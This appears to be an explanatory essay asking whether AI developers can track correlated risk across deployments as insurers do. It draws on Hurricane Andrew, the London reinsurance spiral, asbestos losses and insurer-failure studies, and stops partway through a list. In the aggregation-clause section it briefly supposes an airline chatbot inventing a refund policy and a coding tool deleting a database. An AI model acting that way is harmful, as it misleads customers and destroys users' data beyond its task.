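# Can AI developers manage accumulated exposure as insurers do?

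## How do insurers keep track of losses that could strike together?

Insurers use exposure management to deal with losses that arrive together. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses on one coast can easily pay for a few kitchen fires every month, but one hurricane could damage half of the houses in an afternoon. So insurers record what they could lose on each policy, which they call its exposure. They look for accumulations (also called aggregations), meaning exposure on many policies that one event could strike together. They then estimate what such an event would cost and try to keep that cost within what they can pay. Some insurers that neglected this went bankrupt.

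A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, has a similar problem. Thousands of businesses may use the same model in their own work. Each use is a deployment, with its own permissions, data and possible harm, and the business behind it is the deployer. A single defect in the model, called a common failure mode, can make many deployments fail at once. The proposal is that a developer should list its deployments, estimate the harm that a common failure mode could do across all of them, and keep that figure under a limit, as an insurer does with its policies.

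Parts of this idea have already been published. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that over 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three model providers. They want insurers to track that dependence across their policies and write loss scenarios for a failure, though their advice is mainly for the insurers of AI users and not for developers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that a firm running many AI agents keep a register of them that includes what they share, such as the base model, prompt templates and tool definitions. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, Gomes (2026) argues that a seller of AI subscriptions already runs an insurer's book of business. However, the losses in Gomes's model are the seller's own computing costs when subscribers use more than they pay for, and do not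 include harm to other people.

Two separate questions follow: whether a developer can do with deployments what an insurer does with policies, and whether the evidence that exposure management keeps insurers solvent applies to developers. A developer might copy every step of the practice and still gain little if its failures behave differently from the storms and earthquakes on which insurers learned the method, or if nothing forces it to act on the numbers.

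### Why a large pool helps, and when it does not

An insurer has to set its price, the premium, before it knows its costs. It uses everyone's premiums to pay the claims of the few who have losses, along with its salaries and commissions. Because its estimates can be wrong, it also holds capital, which is money to absorb losses beyond those it expects. If claims exhaust both, the insurer is insolvent. It owes more than it has, and some policyholders may wait a long time for their money or never receive all of it. To make this less likely, an insurer can pay a premium to a reinsurer, which takes over part of its losses.

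Insurance works most of the time because claims come at a predictable rate and each policy suffers its losses independently of the others, two conditions that the American Academy of Actuaries set out in *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001). A kitchen fire in one town does not make one in the next town more likely. A single fire could give an insurer with ten houses a terrible year, but an insurer with a hundred thousand sees nearly the same number of fires every year because good and bad luck roughly cancel out across streets. Gomes relies on the same arithmetic for subscribers. With four times as many independent customers, the expected cost quadruples but the swings around it only double. Relative to the total, the swings halve, so the firm needs less in reserve for each customer.

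Storms violate both conditions. They cause no losses in most years and enormous losses in a few, and those losses fall on everybody in the storm's path. Insuring a second thousand houses on the same coast therefore doubles the loss that one hurricane can cause. The benefit of insuring more houses shrinks as the correlation between losses rises, and it disappears when every policy incurs a loss together.

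The American Academy of Actuaries warned that an insurer's accumulated exposure can keep growing during a long period without catastrophes if the insurer does not monitor it. This can happen because coastal policies bring in premiums and hardly any claims until a storm hits, so an insurer that judges by its recent results will want to sell more of them.

In the model that the actuary Glenn Meyers set out in *Managing the Catastrophe Risk* (1995), an insurer must raise some capital for every policy it adds, and the amount depends on how that policy's losses move with those of the policies it already holds. The first house insured in a town needs little capital, but the five-hundredth needs much more, since a catastrophe that damages it will probably damage the other 499. At some point a policy in another region gives a better return on the capital it ties up, even if its premium looks less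 attractive, and the insurer does better to spread out. Meyers acknowledged that people who buy insurance are concentrated in cities and along coasts, so somebody has to carry the concentrated risk, and in his account policyholders in crowded areas pay more for it. A small insurer may also find it too expensive to do business everywhere, in which case it can buy reinsurance instead.

### From a list of policies to a probable maximum loss

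Exposure management is a routine that insurers repeat as their business changes. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, it starts with management deciding how much the company is willing to lose. That amount depends on the company's capital, the price of reinsurance, and what regulators and rating agencies will accept, among other things. For example, a firm might limit how much capital it is willing to lose in a single event, or decide that its yearly losses should exceed $100 million only once in a century.

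For each policy, the insurer next records the property's location, the cost to repair or replace it, how much of a loss the customer bears first, and the most the insurer will pay (the limit). The location needs some precision. Meyers described systems, fairly new at the time, that turn an address into latitude and longitude and then look up its distance from the ocean or a geological fault. Insurers tracked their premiums by coarse zones until Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, according to Bradshaw (2022) in *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?*, an article first published by RMS, a company that sells catastrophe models. But the American Academy of Actuaries considered even a count of policies in a dangerous area, or the sum of their limits, a powerful measure for its cost.

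Catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to predict losses from past records, as it does for car accidents. Meyers pointed out that no hurricane in recorded insurance history had made a direct hit on Miami or Orlando. No sensible insurer would charge the two cities the same price for windstorm cover, since Miami lies on the coast and Orlando well inland. Past losses can also mislead because people have since built more houses near the sea, and built them differently. A catastrophe model therefore uses simulated events. Meteorologists and engineers specify how hurricanes behave (the drop in pressure at the centre, the radius of the strongest winds, forward speed, the place of landfall, the path), and a computer generates a large set of possible hurricanes, each with a probability. For earthquakes, the list includes magnitude, depth and the length of the rupture.

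The model then applies every event to the insurer's portfolio. It calculates the wind speed at each address and the share of the building's value that the wind would destroy, given the construction of the roof and walls and the protection of the windows. The insurer applies the policy terms and adds up the results to get one loss for each event. The same hurricane can ruin one insurer and barely affect another because the buildings they insure differ in location and value.

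With a loss and a probability for each event, the insurer can draw a curve that shows the chance of losing more than any given sum in a year. For example, if the model has simulated ten thousand years of weather, the insurer can rank those years by loss, largest first. It should expect to exceed the hundredth-largest loss in about one year out of a hundred, and the fiftieth-largest in about one year out of two hundred.

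A point on this curve is a probable maximum loss, which is not a true maximum but the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some stated small probability. A "once in 200 years" loss has a half percent chance of being exceeded every year, or about one in twenty over a decade. The figure means little unless the insurer states the probability and whether the figure covers the worst single event of a year or the whole year's total. The American Academy of Actuaries noted that insurers had used the term for years with no statistical definition. For volcanoes and brush fires, where there might be no model, they would add up the policy limits in an area and multiply that known total by a guessed percentage.

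The insurer then compares the figure with its capital and the loss it is willing to bear. If the figure is too large, the insurer can sell less coverage where its exposure is concentrated, lower the maximum it will pay on each policy, or buy reinsurance. Some insurers sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose part of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The reinsurer then has the same problem on a larger scale. It must find out what the insurers it covers have insured, and add up the exposure to one storm across all of them.

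### A thousand houses and one storm

A hypothetical insurer has $50 million of capital and covers 1,000 houses, all in the same coastal district, for $300,000 each.

Fires pose little risk to the insurer. If each house has a one-in-500 chance of burning down in a given year, independently of the others, the insurer should expect two fires a year and $600,000 in claims. It would see more than ten fires in a year less than once every 100,000 years, and it would take 167 fires to exhaust its capital.

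Suppose a very crude catastrophe model for storms has only four events, and at most one of them happens in a year.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Houses hit | Damage to each | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 200 | 10% | $6m | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 1.9% | 400 | 20% | $24m | 2.5% |
| Severe | 0.4% | 600 | 40% | $72m | 0.6% |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 800 | 60% | $144m | 0.2% |

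The once-in-100-years loss is $24 million, because the chance of a larger loss is only 0.6 percent. Managers who used that measure would compare that loss with $50 million of capital and see no cause for alarm. For the same houses and weather, the once-in-200-years loss is $72 million, which is more than the capital.

Now the severe storm arrives. It hits 600 houses and destroys 40 percent of the value of each, $120,000 a house, for a loss of $72 million. That is $22 million more than the insurer has, and it is insolvent. (The example leaves out premiums, which would help a little.)

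Suppose instead that the insurer had bought reinsurance that pays up to $40 million of the loss from one storm, above the first $20 million. The insurer would pay the first $20 million, the reinsurer the next $40 million, and the insurer the remaining $12 million. The insurer would pay $32 million in total and survive with $18 million of capital, less the price of the reinsurance. The extreme storm would still bankrupt it, because it would have to pay $104 million of that loss itself. The reinsurance reduces its chance of being ruined by a storm from 0.6 percent a year to 0.2 percent.

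The insurer could also have survived the severe storm by covering no more than 416 houses in its path, or by capping its payment for wind damage at $80,000 a house, which would have reduced its loss to $48 million. Under the cap, the homeowners would have borne the other $24 million themselves. All these measures determine who pays for the damage, and none of them makes a roof stronger. Insurers do spend money on stronger roofs as well. Trout and colleagues give the example of the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, a research body that tests whole houses in a wind tunnel. But that is a separate activity, and an insurer can manage its exposure well without making the houses any less fragile.

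### The disaster scenarios at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London publishes its requirements for tracking losses that could strike together. It is a market rather than a single insurer. Its members provide capital to separate syndicates, each of which insures risks and is run by a managing agent, and a central body supervises them all. That body has to watch for accumulation both within each syndicate and across the market, where, for example, fifty syndicates could each insure a modest share of the property on the same coast.

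Record-keeping starts with risk codes. Managing agents must allocate every policy to one or more of them (Turk, 2026, *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes*), and Lloyd's revises the codes as business changes. One of the six new codes for 2027 is for damage to high-performance computers used to mine digital assets or to train and run large language models. A mistake made by a model would not fall under this code.

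Lloyd's estimates losses from events using catastrophe models and a set of prescribed scenarios. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists the compulsory scenarios, for which all syndicates estimate their losses. They include a Florida windstorm, a California earthquake, a UK flood, terrorism and cyber risks. Syndicates must report on specialist scenarios, such as an aviation collision, the loss of a major industrial complex or a liability event, only if their estimated losses pass a threshold. Each syndicate must also devise two scenarios of its own, for the largest accumulations that the standard list misses. This last requirement is sensible because the people who wrote the policies are more likely than a central office to know which unusual events would cause them large losses.

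A syndicate can estimate its loss from a scenario without knowing how probable the scenario is. It reads the description, works out which of its policies would pay out, and reports the total. For windstorms, this provides a check on the models. For terrorism, cyberattacks and liability, scenarios may be more dependable than models, because nobody has a long, stable record from which to estimate frequencies. However, a syndicate can misjudge the size of a loss as easily as its likelihood.

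Syndicates report these losses twice a year for the business they have in force, and again as forecasts when they plan the year ahead. Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) requires a realistic forecast of the largest loss the syndicate anticipates; in earlier years some had reported the upper end of their appetite, well above the business they expected to write. The guidelines also limit a scenario loss to a share of the capital that Lloyd's assesses the syndicate to need plus its forecast profit. The loss may not exceed 80 percent of that sum before reinsurance, or 30 percent after it. For syndicates that have their own capital models, the two scenarios they devise themselves are exempt. A syndicate that expects to exceed a limit must tell Lloyd's beforehand, according to Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*.

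These ceilings are much stricter than a requirement to survive one catastrophe. If the house insurer above were a syndicate with $50 million of assessed capital and no forecast profit, it could lose at most $40 million before reinsurance and $15 million after it. The severe storm cost $72 million before reinsurance and $32 million after it, so the insurer would have broken both limits even with the reinsurance that let it survive. Lloyd's says it is cautious because the market has to be able to withstand several catastrophes in the same year. A syndicate exactly at the 30 percent ceiling could take three such losses before its capital and profit ran out, but the reinsured house insurer could not have taken two severe storms.

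The modelled figures have limits of their own. Lloyd's collects the loss that each syndicate expects to exceed once in 30 years and, for setting capital, once in 200 years. Syndicates with their own models must also show that their once-in-500-years claims are no more than 135 percent of their once-in-200-years claims. Without such a rule, a syndicate could look safe at the point measured but face far larger losses just beyond it, as the house insurer did between 100 years and 200. Lloyd's also has syndicates rerun their capital calculations with heavier natural catastrophe losses than their models predict, including a 25 percent increase for their most important combination of region and peril other than US windstorms.

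Lloyd's also revises the scenarios. In late 2025 it began work on four new cyber scenarios, after the market complained about the relevance of the existing ones. It wanted syndicates to report against both the old and new scenarios during 2026 so that it could compare the losses. But when Insurance Times reported on the plans in May 2026, Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of market performance, spoke of replacing only one scenario, probably by the fourth quarter. Turk said the ways a cyber loss can arise change constantly, unlike those of a major property loss. A Florida hurricane scenario can stay in use for many years with updated values, but a software scenario becomes outdated much sooner and has to be rewritten.

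### One defect, many claims

An insurer can use a map to find where its losses on houses could accumulate, but this doesn't work for a faulty product. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes to people the customer has harmed, and a thermostat maker with one bad production run may owe money for fires in twenty cities over several years, connected only by their shared cause. A change in legal doctrine can also be a shared cause. According to Trout and colleagues, one appeal ruling can raise the expected claims on many unrelated policies at once, and unforeseen changes of this kind helped bring parts of the American liability market close to collapse in the 1980s.

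Liability insurers deal with the problem partly through contract wording. An aggregation clause, often called a batch clause in product insurance, treats claims with a specified link as one loss. The link may be a single event, a common cause, or a defect shared by one batch of goods. This grouping can decide who pays, because policies commonly have a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, and a limit on what the insurer pays for each loss. The total amounts the customer bears and the insurer pays therefore depend on how many losses are counted.

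In the thermostat example, with invented numbers, the maker bears the first $50,000 of each loss and the insurer pays up to $5 million for each. Five hundred fires cost $40,000 each, or $20 million in all. If every fire is a separate loss, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the clause groups them into one loss, the maker bears $50,000 once and the insurer pays its full $5 million. If each fire instead cost $200,000, the insurer would pay $75 million for separate losses, unless the policy also capped the total for the year, but still only $5 million if they were grouped. The clause can therefore favour either side, and neither can know which when they sign. The insurer still values the clause because it sets a known limit on what one defect can cost the insurer under that policy.

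Reinsurance payments also depend on whether claims count as one loss or many. A reinsurer that pays only the part of each loss above $20 million will pay nothing on five hundred small claims if they count as separate losses, even if they total more than $20 million. An insurer therefore wants the wording of its reinsurance to match that of the policies it sells. Otherwise, the same claims may count as one loss under a customer's policy but as many under the reinsurance.

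Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers covering AI consider stating in the contract what must link claims for them to count as one loss. Grouping claims by model version could combine an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy with a coding tool that deletes a database, though the two may have nothing else in common. To group claims by defect, somebody has to prove that failures months apart had the same origin, which takes good records of what each system did. Trout and colleagues also warn that without suitable logs, nobody can enforce a policy's exclusion for failures of the underlying model.

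A grouping clause normally works only within one policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that a fault in an upstream model simultaneously affects every insured business that deployed the model, with no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. If one insurer has sold a thousand of those businesses separate policies with limits of $1 million, it could owe $1 billion for one defect, even after grouping the claims under each policy. To anticipate such a loss, the insurer needs an inventory like the property insurer's that records the name of the model instead of the address.

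The developer is in the same position as the thermostat maker. A shared defect could lead to claims against it from every deployment. If its policy grouped those claims, the insurer would pay only up to one limit for all of them, and the developer would have to pay the rest.

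## What happened to insurers that lost track of their exposure?

Some insurers have gone bankrupt because they did not know how much one event could cost them. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 bankrupted 58 insurance companies, and roughly half of the city's policyholders never received a payment, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. But most insurer failures have more ordinary causes, such as charging too little, so the famous disasters are a poor guide to how often insurers fail because they lost track of their exposure.

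Insurers have lost track of their exposure in different ways. Before 1992, insurers in Florida had stopped counting how much property they covered near the coast. In London in the late 1980s, reinsurers knew what their own contracts said but not where a loss would go after they passed it on. Insurers of companies that made or used asbestos did not know for decades that they had any exposure to add up.

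### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992. In *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, Lecomte and Gahagan (1998) put the insured loss at $15.5 billion. The most expensive hurricane before it, Hugo in 1989, had cost insurers $4.2 billion.

Few people in the industry had thought such a loss possible. Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane model in the 1980s, told Business Insurance that people had put the worst case at about $7 billion, while the model gave figures of up to $60 billion. Some insurers were running the model before Andrew but didn't believe its results.

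Insurers estimated future losses from past ones and adjusted for recent trends. Claims Journal (2012) reported that this method did not account for the growing population and property values along the coast. Lecomte and Gahagan give the value of insured coastal property in Florida as $333 billion in 1980 and $872 billion in 1993. Some of the increase was inflation, and insured values in the whole country grew about as fast, so an insurer might not have noticed anything unusual about Florida. But the 1970s and 1980s had been quiet for hurricanes, so the loss records contained almost nothing about what a storm would do to all the new houses.

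Few insurers could have looked up their exposure in their own files. Some tracked it with pushpins in a map, one broker recalled in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Reinsurers usually saw insured values only for a whole state, and one who worked in the business then said county-level data would have seemed "crazy granular". In Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017), an insurance agent near Homestead, the town that Andrew wrecked, remembered companies telling him they were driving street by street to count the homes they covered.

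Reinsurers also judged an insurer's exposure by its share of the industry's premiums. This works if the houses each company insures are spread out in the same way. Suppose a company collects 1 percent of Florida's premiums, and its reinsurer expects it to bear 1 percent of the loss from a hurricane. If all the houses it insures are in southern Dade County and the storm hits there, its share of the loss will be far larger. Price competition makes the measure less accurate, because an insurer that cuts its premiums appears to have less exposure even if it still insures the same houses.

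Within three months of the storm, Clark argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that nobody should have been surprised. Hugo's maximum winds had been nearly identical to Andrew's, but Hugo hit South Carolina, while Andrew hit Dade County, which alone had more than half as many people as that entire state. By this account, most of the difference between the two losses came from what stood in the storm's path, which an insurer could have counted without knowing any meteorology. The comparison is a little too simple, because meteorologists later moved Andrew from Category 4 to Category 5, the top of the scale, and Lecomte and Gahagan add that building code violations and shortages of materials and workers increased the losses. But these factors don't cancel out a population gap of that size.

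Lecomte and Gahagan count nine insurers that became insolvent as a direct result of the storm. Eight were Florida companies with between $1.4 million and $4.4 million of surplus each. Surplus is what an insurer owns minus what it owes, and it serves as the insurer's capital. The ninth, an Oklahoma company with most of its policies in Florida, had $24 million. Together the nine had about $43 million, and their failures left more than $400 million of claims unpaid. One of them, Ocean Casualty, had 21,000 homeowners' policies, according to the R Street Institute's *Florida's Failing Insurers* (2022), which works out at about $120 of surplus per policy. Ocean Casualty may also have had reinsurance, but evidently not enough to keep it solvent.

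Better records alone might not have saved these companies. Most had already lost between 9 and 68 percent of their surplus, and six had existed only since the mid-1980s. A company with $120 to cover each house it insured could tell without a catastrophe model that a hurricane could ruin it. Poor tracking also cannot explain why these insurers failed and others did not, since many survivors tracked their exposure just as badly.

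Hurricane Andrew cost State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, $4 billion and made it insolvent, according to *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (Stipp, 1997). The company survived because its parent, State Farm's car insurance company, put in emergency capital, not because of any skill in managing its exposure.

Published counts of the failures range from seven to sixteen, partly because people count different things. A report from the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, gave eight insolvencies, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). It listed separately the "technical insolvencies" of subsidiaries that needed a parent's money to pay their claims, and including those gives a higher number. Lecomte and Gahagan mention a tenth company that failed because it had to contribute to the unpaid claims of the other nine. UPI (2002) reported eleven bankruptcies.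 In Investment Weekly News' *How Hurricane Andrew Wrecked and Rebuilt an Industry* (2017), a Munich Re meteorologist also estimated eleven and said another 30 companies had lost a quarter of their surplus. Stipp counts twelve. The institute's later figure of at least sixteen covers both 1992 and 1993, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), so it probably includes companies that took longer to collapse. These differences may not explain the whole range. A count of bankruptcies would also leave out State Farm Fire, which matters more than the differences between the counts because it lost about ten times what the failed companies left unpaid.

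Other insurers and their customers helped pay for the failures. Florida's guaranty fund covered claims against insolvent insurers by charging solvent ones a share of their premiums, limited by law to 2 percent a year, or about $70 million. By December 1992 the fund had run out of money for 18,000 claims against six failed insurers, and a seventh insurer, with 9,300 policyholders, had just collapsed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida's Insurance Net Needs Help After Storm*. The guaranty funds' national association later put the total at nearly 25,000 claims and $500 million, PropertyCasualty360 reported. Florida's legislature let the fund borrow up to $500 million and repay it through an extra charge on policies across the state, including those of homeowners who had chosen careful insurers.

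An insurer that discovers accumulated exposure late may not be free to reduce it. Thirty-nine of the surviving insurers planned to drop 844,433 policies, partly because catastrophe models had shown that they had more exposure than they had realised. Florida first froze cancellations, then barred each insurer from dropping more than 5 percent of its property policies in the state each year.

Many homeowners ended up with an insurer of last resort that the state had created. At its peak in 1996 it had 937,000 policies, and its probable maximum loss from a once-in-100-years hurricane was $4.8 billion. By February 1998 private companies had taken over many of the policies, leaving it with 372,000. The number of policies had fallen by 60 percent but the probable maximum loss by only 43 percent, to $2.75 billion, so a manager who watched only the number of policies would have overestimated the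 drop in risk. Nearly three quarters of the remaining policies were in three counties in south Florida, presumably because private insurers had preferred to take houses elsewhere.

### The London spiral

Reinsurers also buy reinsurance, and in the London market of the late 1980s they bought much of it from one another. The usual contract was excess-of-loss cover, which pays the part of a loss above a set amount. Charles Kline, president of a reinsurer in Bermuda, told Stipp that company A would recover its loss from B, and B would recover from C, which had passed the risk back to A.

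In an invented example, three reinsurers each keep the first $10 million of any storm loss and have bought cover for the next $150 million. A buys its cover from B, B from C, and C from A. A storm costs A $100 million. A keeps $10 million and passes $90 million to B, which keeps $10 million and passes $80 million to C, which keeps $10 million and passes $70 million back to A. A has already paid its $10 million for this storm, so it claims from B again, until its $150 million of cover runs out. After that, A bears whatever comes back to it.

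| Reinsurer | Claims received | Passed on | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $230m | $150m | $80m |
| B | $150m | $140m | $10m |
| C | $140m | $130m | $10m |
| Total | $520m | $420m | $100m |

The three companies handle $520 million of claims for a storm that cost $100 million. The reinsurance has moved only $20 million of the loss away from A, which had expected to keep $10 million but has to pay $80 million.

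If A had bought $300 million of cover instead, with everything else the same, B would have run out of cover first. B would have kept $80 million of the loss and A only $10 million, even though A had reinsured the damaged property. A reinsurer's final loss depended less on what it had covered than on how much cover everyone else had bought. Kline told Stipp that the winners were those who "had the most protection or had gone outside the system for coverage".

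Reinsurer A could have kept perfect records of its own contracts and still misjudged its exposure, because the missing information was in the files of B and C. Insurers before Hurricane Andrew could at least have counted the houses they covered. A London reinsurer would have had to trace its contracts through its competitors' books to find its real exposure, or else set a firm limit on how much cover it sold to other reinsurers.

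Stipp writes that most reinsurers had set no upper limit on their cover, because experts in the mid-1980s had estimated that the worst disaster would cost insurers less than $10 billion. Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989, followed by windstorms across Europe in 1990 and Typhoon Mireille in Japan in 1991, and the claims passed repeatedly from one reinsurer to another. Some Lloyd's syndicates suffered some of the heaviest losses.

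### Asbestos at Lloyd's

Lloyd's was meanwhile receiving claims from the United States on liability policies that its syndicates had sold decades earlier. Manufacturers and builders had used asbestos widely as insulation. People who breathe in its fibres can develop cancer or lung disease, but often not until twenty to forty years later. The policies typically covered injuries that occurred during the policy year, no matter when the victim claimed. If a shipyard worker had breathed in the fibres from 1950 to 1970, lawyers could argue that the injury had occurred in each of those years. American courts often held that every policy from first exposure to diagnosis had to contribute.

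So one cause could lead to claims on policies from thirty or forty years, sold to hundreds of companies. An underwriter looking for accumulations in 1965 would have asked which of that year's policies a single fire or explosion could affect. Only one with unusual foresight would have added up the policies sold to insulation makers, shipyards and builders, and included those from 1955 as well.

Lloyd's structure spread the damage to people who had nothing to do with those policies. Each syndicate was formally a new venture every year, and its capital came from individuals called Names, who had unlimited liability for losses. When a year's accounts closed, the members for that year paid the members for a later year to take over any claims still to come. If the old members paid too little, the new ones had to make up the difference. Names who joined in the 1980s therefore paid claims on policies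 sold long before they joined. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business for 1988 to 1992 from asbestos, pollution, natural catastrophes and the spiral, and many Names were ruined. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a separate company, Equitas, so that the market could carry on.

American insurers had the same trouble. AM Best estimated that at the end of 2003 they were still $38.5 billion short of what they would need for asbestos and environmental claims (Insurance Journal, *P/C Insurers’ Loss Reserves “Remain Deficient” Says Best Report*, 2004).

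However, liability claims arrive slowly, so insurers have more time to respond than the small Florida companies, which had to find cash within weeks of a hurricane. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) followed the 30 insurers that in 2002 had added the most to their estimates of what old claims would cost. The reasons included asbestos, environmental, workplace injury and medical malpractice claims. At nine of the 30, the later additions exceeded their entire 2001 surplus, so they would have been insolvent then if their accounts had shown the true cost. Yet 80 percent of the 30 were still selling insurance at the time of the study and were not in financial difficulty. They had been able to raise prices, find new capital or leave a bad line of business while the claims came in.

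A defect in an AI model could resemble asbestos in that it might be present in every deployment for a long time before anyone learns that it does harm. A list of deployments would not reveal the defect, but the developer would know whom to warn once someone found it.

### How often do catastrophes ruin insurers?

AM Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers, has records of impaired American property and casualty insurers going back to 1969. It counts an insurer as impaired once a regulator first takes official action showing that the company cannot operate normally, has less capital than the law requires, or is in a financial condition that worries the regulator (Carrier Management, 2013). This category is wider than insolvency, yet only about one company in 125 became impaired in an average year between 1969 and 2002.

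AM Best identified the main cause of 562 of the 871 impairments in those 34 years, according to Insurance Journal. The most common, at 37.2 percent, was inadequate prices or reserves (the money an insurer sets aside for claims on policies it has already sold). Growing too fast came second at 17.3 percent and alleged fraud third at 8.5 percent, so the share for catastrophes must have been below 8.5 percent. A later AM Best review, covering 1969 to 2010, attributed about 7 percent to natural catastrophes and about 40 percent to prices and reserves, PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported. Poor tracking has certainly ruined some insurers, but on these figures most failures had other causes.

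More recent counts seem to reverse the order. *Catastrophe Losses Drove 2021 Property-Casualty Insurer Impairments* (2023) counts 413 insurers that became impaired between 2000 and 2021. It attributes 28 of these impairments to catastrophes, the leading identified cause, followed by 25 to fraud. The newest update, AM Best's *US Property/Casualty Impairments in 2024 Fell Sharply* (2026), extends the period to 2024 and counts 433 impairments, with 39 from catastrophes and still 25 from fraud.

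The figures do not show that catastrophes have become the main cause of insurer failures, because AM Best gives a specific cause for only 115 of the 433 impairments, about a quarter. The older study gave one for nearly two thirds. The other causes AM Best names in its announcement are trouble at affiliated companies, rapid growth and investment losses. It does not mention reserves or prices, which had led the list for decades. This change may owe more to how AM Best now classifies cases than to any change in the insurers. The 39 catastrophe cases make up 34 percent of impairments with a known cause but only 9 percent of the total. The true share is probably closer to 9 percent, since hurricanes are easy to recognise and are unlikely to account for many of the unexplained cases.

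Catastrophes may nonetheless be ruining more insurers than they used to. Seven of the 17 American impairments in 2021 followed hurricanes, mostly in Louisiana. Canada's Property and Casualty Insurance Compensation Corporation, which protects the customers of failed insurers, has catalogued 547 failures of property, casualty and life insurers since 2000 in more than 55 jurisdictions. Gambrill (2023) reported that the corporation identified catastrophes as the main cause of about 30 percent of the property and casualty failures in 2021 and 2022. Two years are too few to establish a trend, especially because the corporation also found that failures cluster. A country may go ten or twenty years without one and then lose several insurers in two or three years. A low average from a quiet period, such as Florida's twenty years with few hurricanes, is therefore weak evidence that catastrophes are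 under control.

The number of failures attributed to catastrophes is not the number of insurers that lost track of their exposure. Some insurers may have known exactly what they could lose and taken the chance. Others lost track but are listed under a different cause. The Canadian catalogue lists poor diversification, including too much business in one region, under internal control and operations, and an insurer ruined by asbestos claims would probably appear in AM Best's figures under inadequate reserves. The American Academy of Actuaries concluded that insolvency has no single leading cause and that the causes on such lists often overlap. It described the 36 insurers that failed between 2005 and 2009 as generally small, fairly new, or concentrated in one state or type of insurance, and found signs of poor management such as too little reinsurance, rapid growth and bad data.

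Concentration is loosely associated with failure among insurers. Marchena, Kaufman and Yao (2012), in *A Review of Historical Insurance Company Impairments*, sorted American insurers by the share of their group's premium that came from its largest state. Between 1996 and 2010, 6.9 percent of the companies in the most spread-out groups became impaired, compared with 14.4 percent in the most concentrated. They did not test whether the difference was statistically significant or try to establish causes, and they found no consistent pattern among middle-sized groups. They also found that insurers that passed on more than half of their premiums to reinsurers became impaired more than twice as often as those that passed on less than a quarter. This may be because weak companies need more reinsurance, not because reinsurance is dangerous. Little can be learned from such figures without comparing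 insurers that differ mainly in how well they manage their exposure.

Only one of the 17 impairments in 2012 came from catastrophe losses, even though these losses had exceeded $40 billion in North America in both 2011 and 2012. Anthony Diodato, a group vice president at AM Best, told Carrier Management that insurers had become far more diligent in monitoring their concentrations. His conclusion is plausible, but $40 billion in losses spread over many events and a whole continent is easier for insurers to withstand than $15.5 billion from one storm.

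Florida had another run of insurer failures between 2017 and early 2022, long after its insurers had begun using catastrophe models. Seven failed, three of them in the first four months of 2022, although no hurricane had struck the state since 2018. The seven had several times as many policyholders as the small companies that Hurricane Andrew had put out of business. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, blamed a sharp rise in lawsuits over claims such as those for roofs and water damage. One of the seven had also suffered from storms in Texas and Louisiana, but it had been losing money on its policies for years before that.

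## Do insurers with better exposure management survive more often?

Hurricane Andrew ruined several insurers that had too much property in its path, but many others with equally poor records survived. Testing whether better exposure management helps would mean grading many insurers on how well they track their exposure, then comparing failure rates across the grades among insurers similar in size, capital and the places where they do business. None of the studies below makes this comparison, though another study may. Studies of insurer failures have had no measure of how well the companies tracked their exposure, and studies that grade risk management have mostly measured its effect on profits or share prices.

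### Profit and firm value are not survival

An insurer survives if it can keep paying its claims. Researchers usually measure its profit as return on equity (the year's profit divided by the shareholders' money in the company) or return on assets (the year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns). They often measure firm value with Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in the accounts.

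A decision can improve one of these and harm another. The house insurer in the earlier example bought reinsurance that cut its annual chance of being ruined by a storm from 0.6 percent to 0.2 percent. Suppose the reinsurance costs $1 million a year, and an identical insurer doesn't buy it. Over eight years, there is an 82 percent chance that no storm is large enough for the reinsurance to pay anything. If none is, a study of those years would show that both companies survived and that the one without reinsurance made $8 million more. Investors might also value that company more highly.

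Profit has some connection with survival. *Why do insurers fail?* (De Bandt and Overton, 2020) compared 437 impaired insurers in the United States, Britain, France, Japan and the Netherlands with healthy ones. A property or liability insurer had about a 0.5 percent chance of becoming impaired in a year. A return on assets one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) reduced that chance by 0.28 percentage points, while high running costs increased it. But these results mostly describe companies that lose money for years before they fail, whereas an insurer that covers too many houses on one coast can report excellent profits until a storm hits.

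Some researchers treat survival and profit as interchangeable outcomes. In *The Benefits of Implementing Enterprise Risk Management*, Acharyya and Mutenga (2013) say they aim to test whether risk management helps an insurer survive, but the results they report are profit ratios.

### Studies that grade risk management

Most of this research concerns enterprise risk management, in which a company manages all its risks together, including investments, fraud and computer failures as well as claims. Exposure management is only one part of this, so a company could get a high grade for enterprise risk management despite keeping poor records of what it insures, or the reverse.

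Fung (2024), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Enhance Insurers' Resilience?*, a study for the Society of Actuaries, looked at 413 listed insurers in 62 jurisdictions between 2017 and 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic was in one way a good test, because it struck many policies at once, through deaths and cancelled events among other things. Fung gave each insurer one point for each of six features that it disclosed in its financial statements:

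- a chief risk officer
- a risk committee
- risk assessments at least twice a year
- reports to the board at least twice a year
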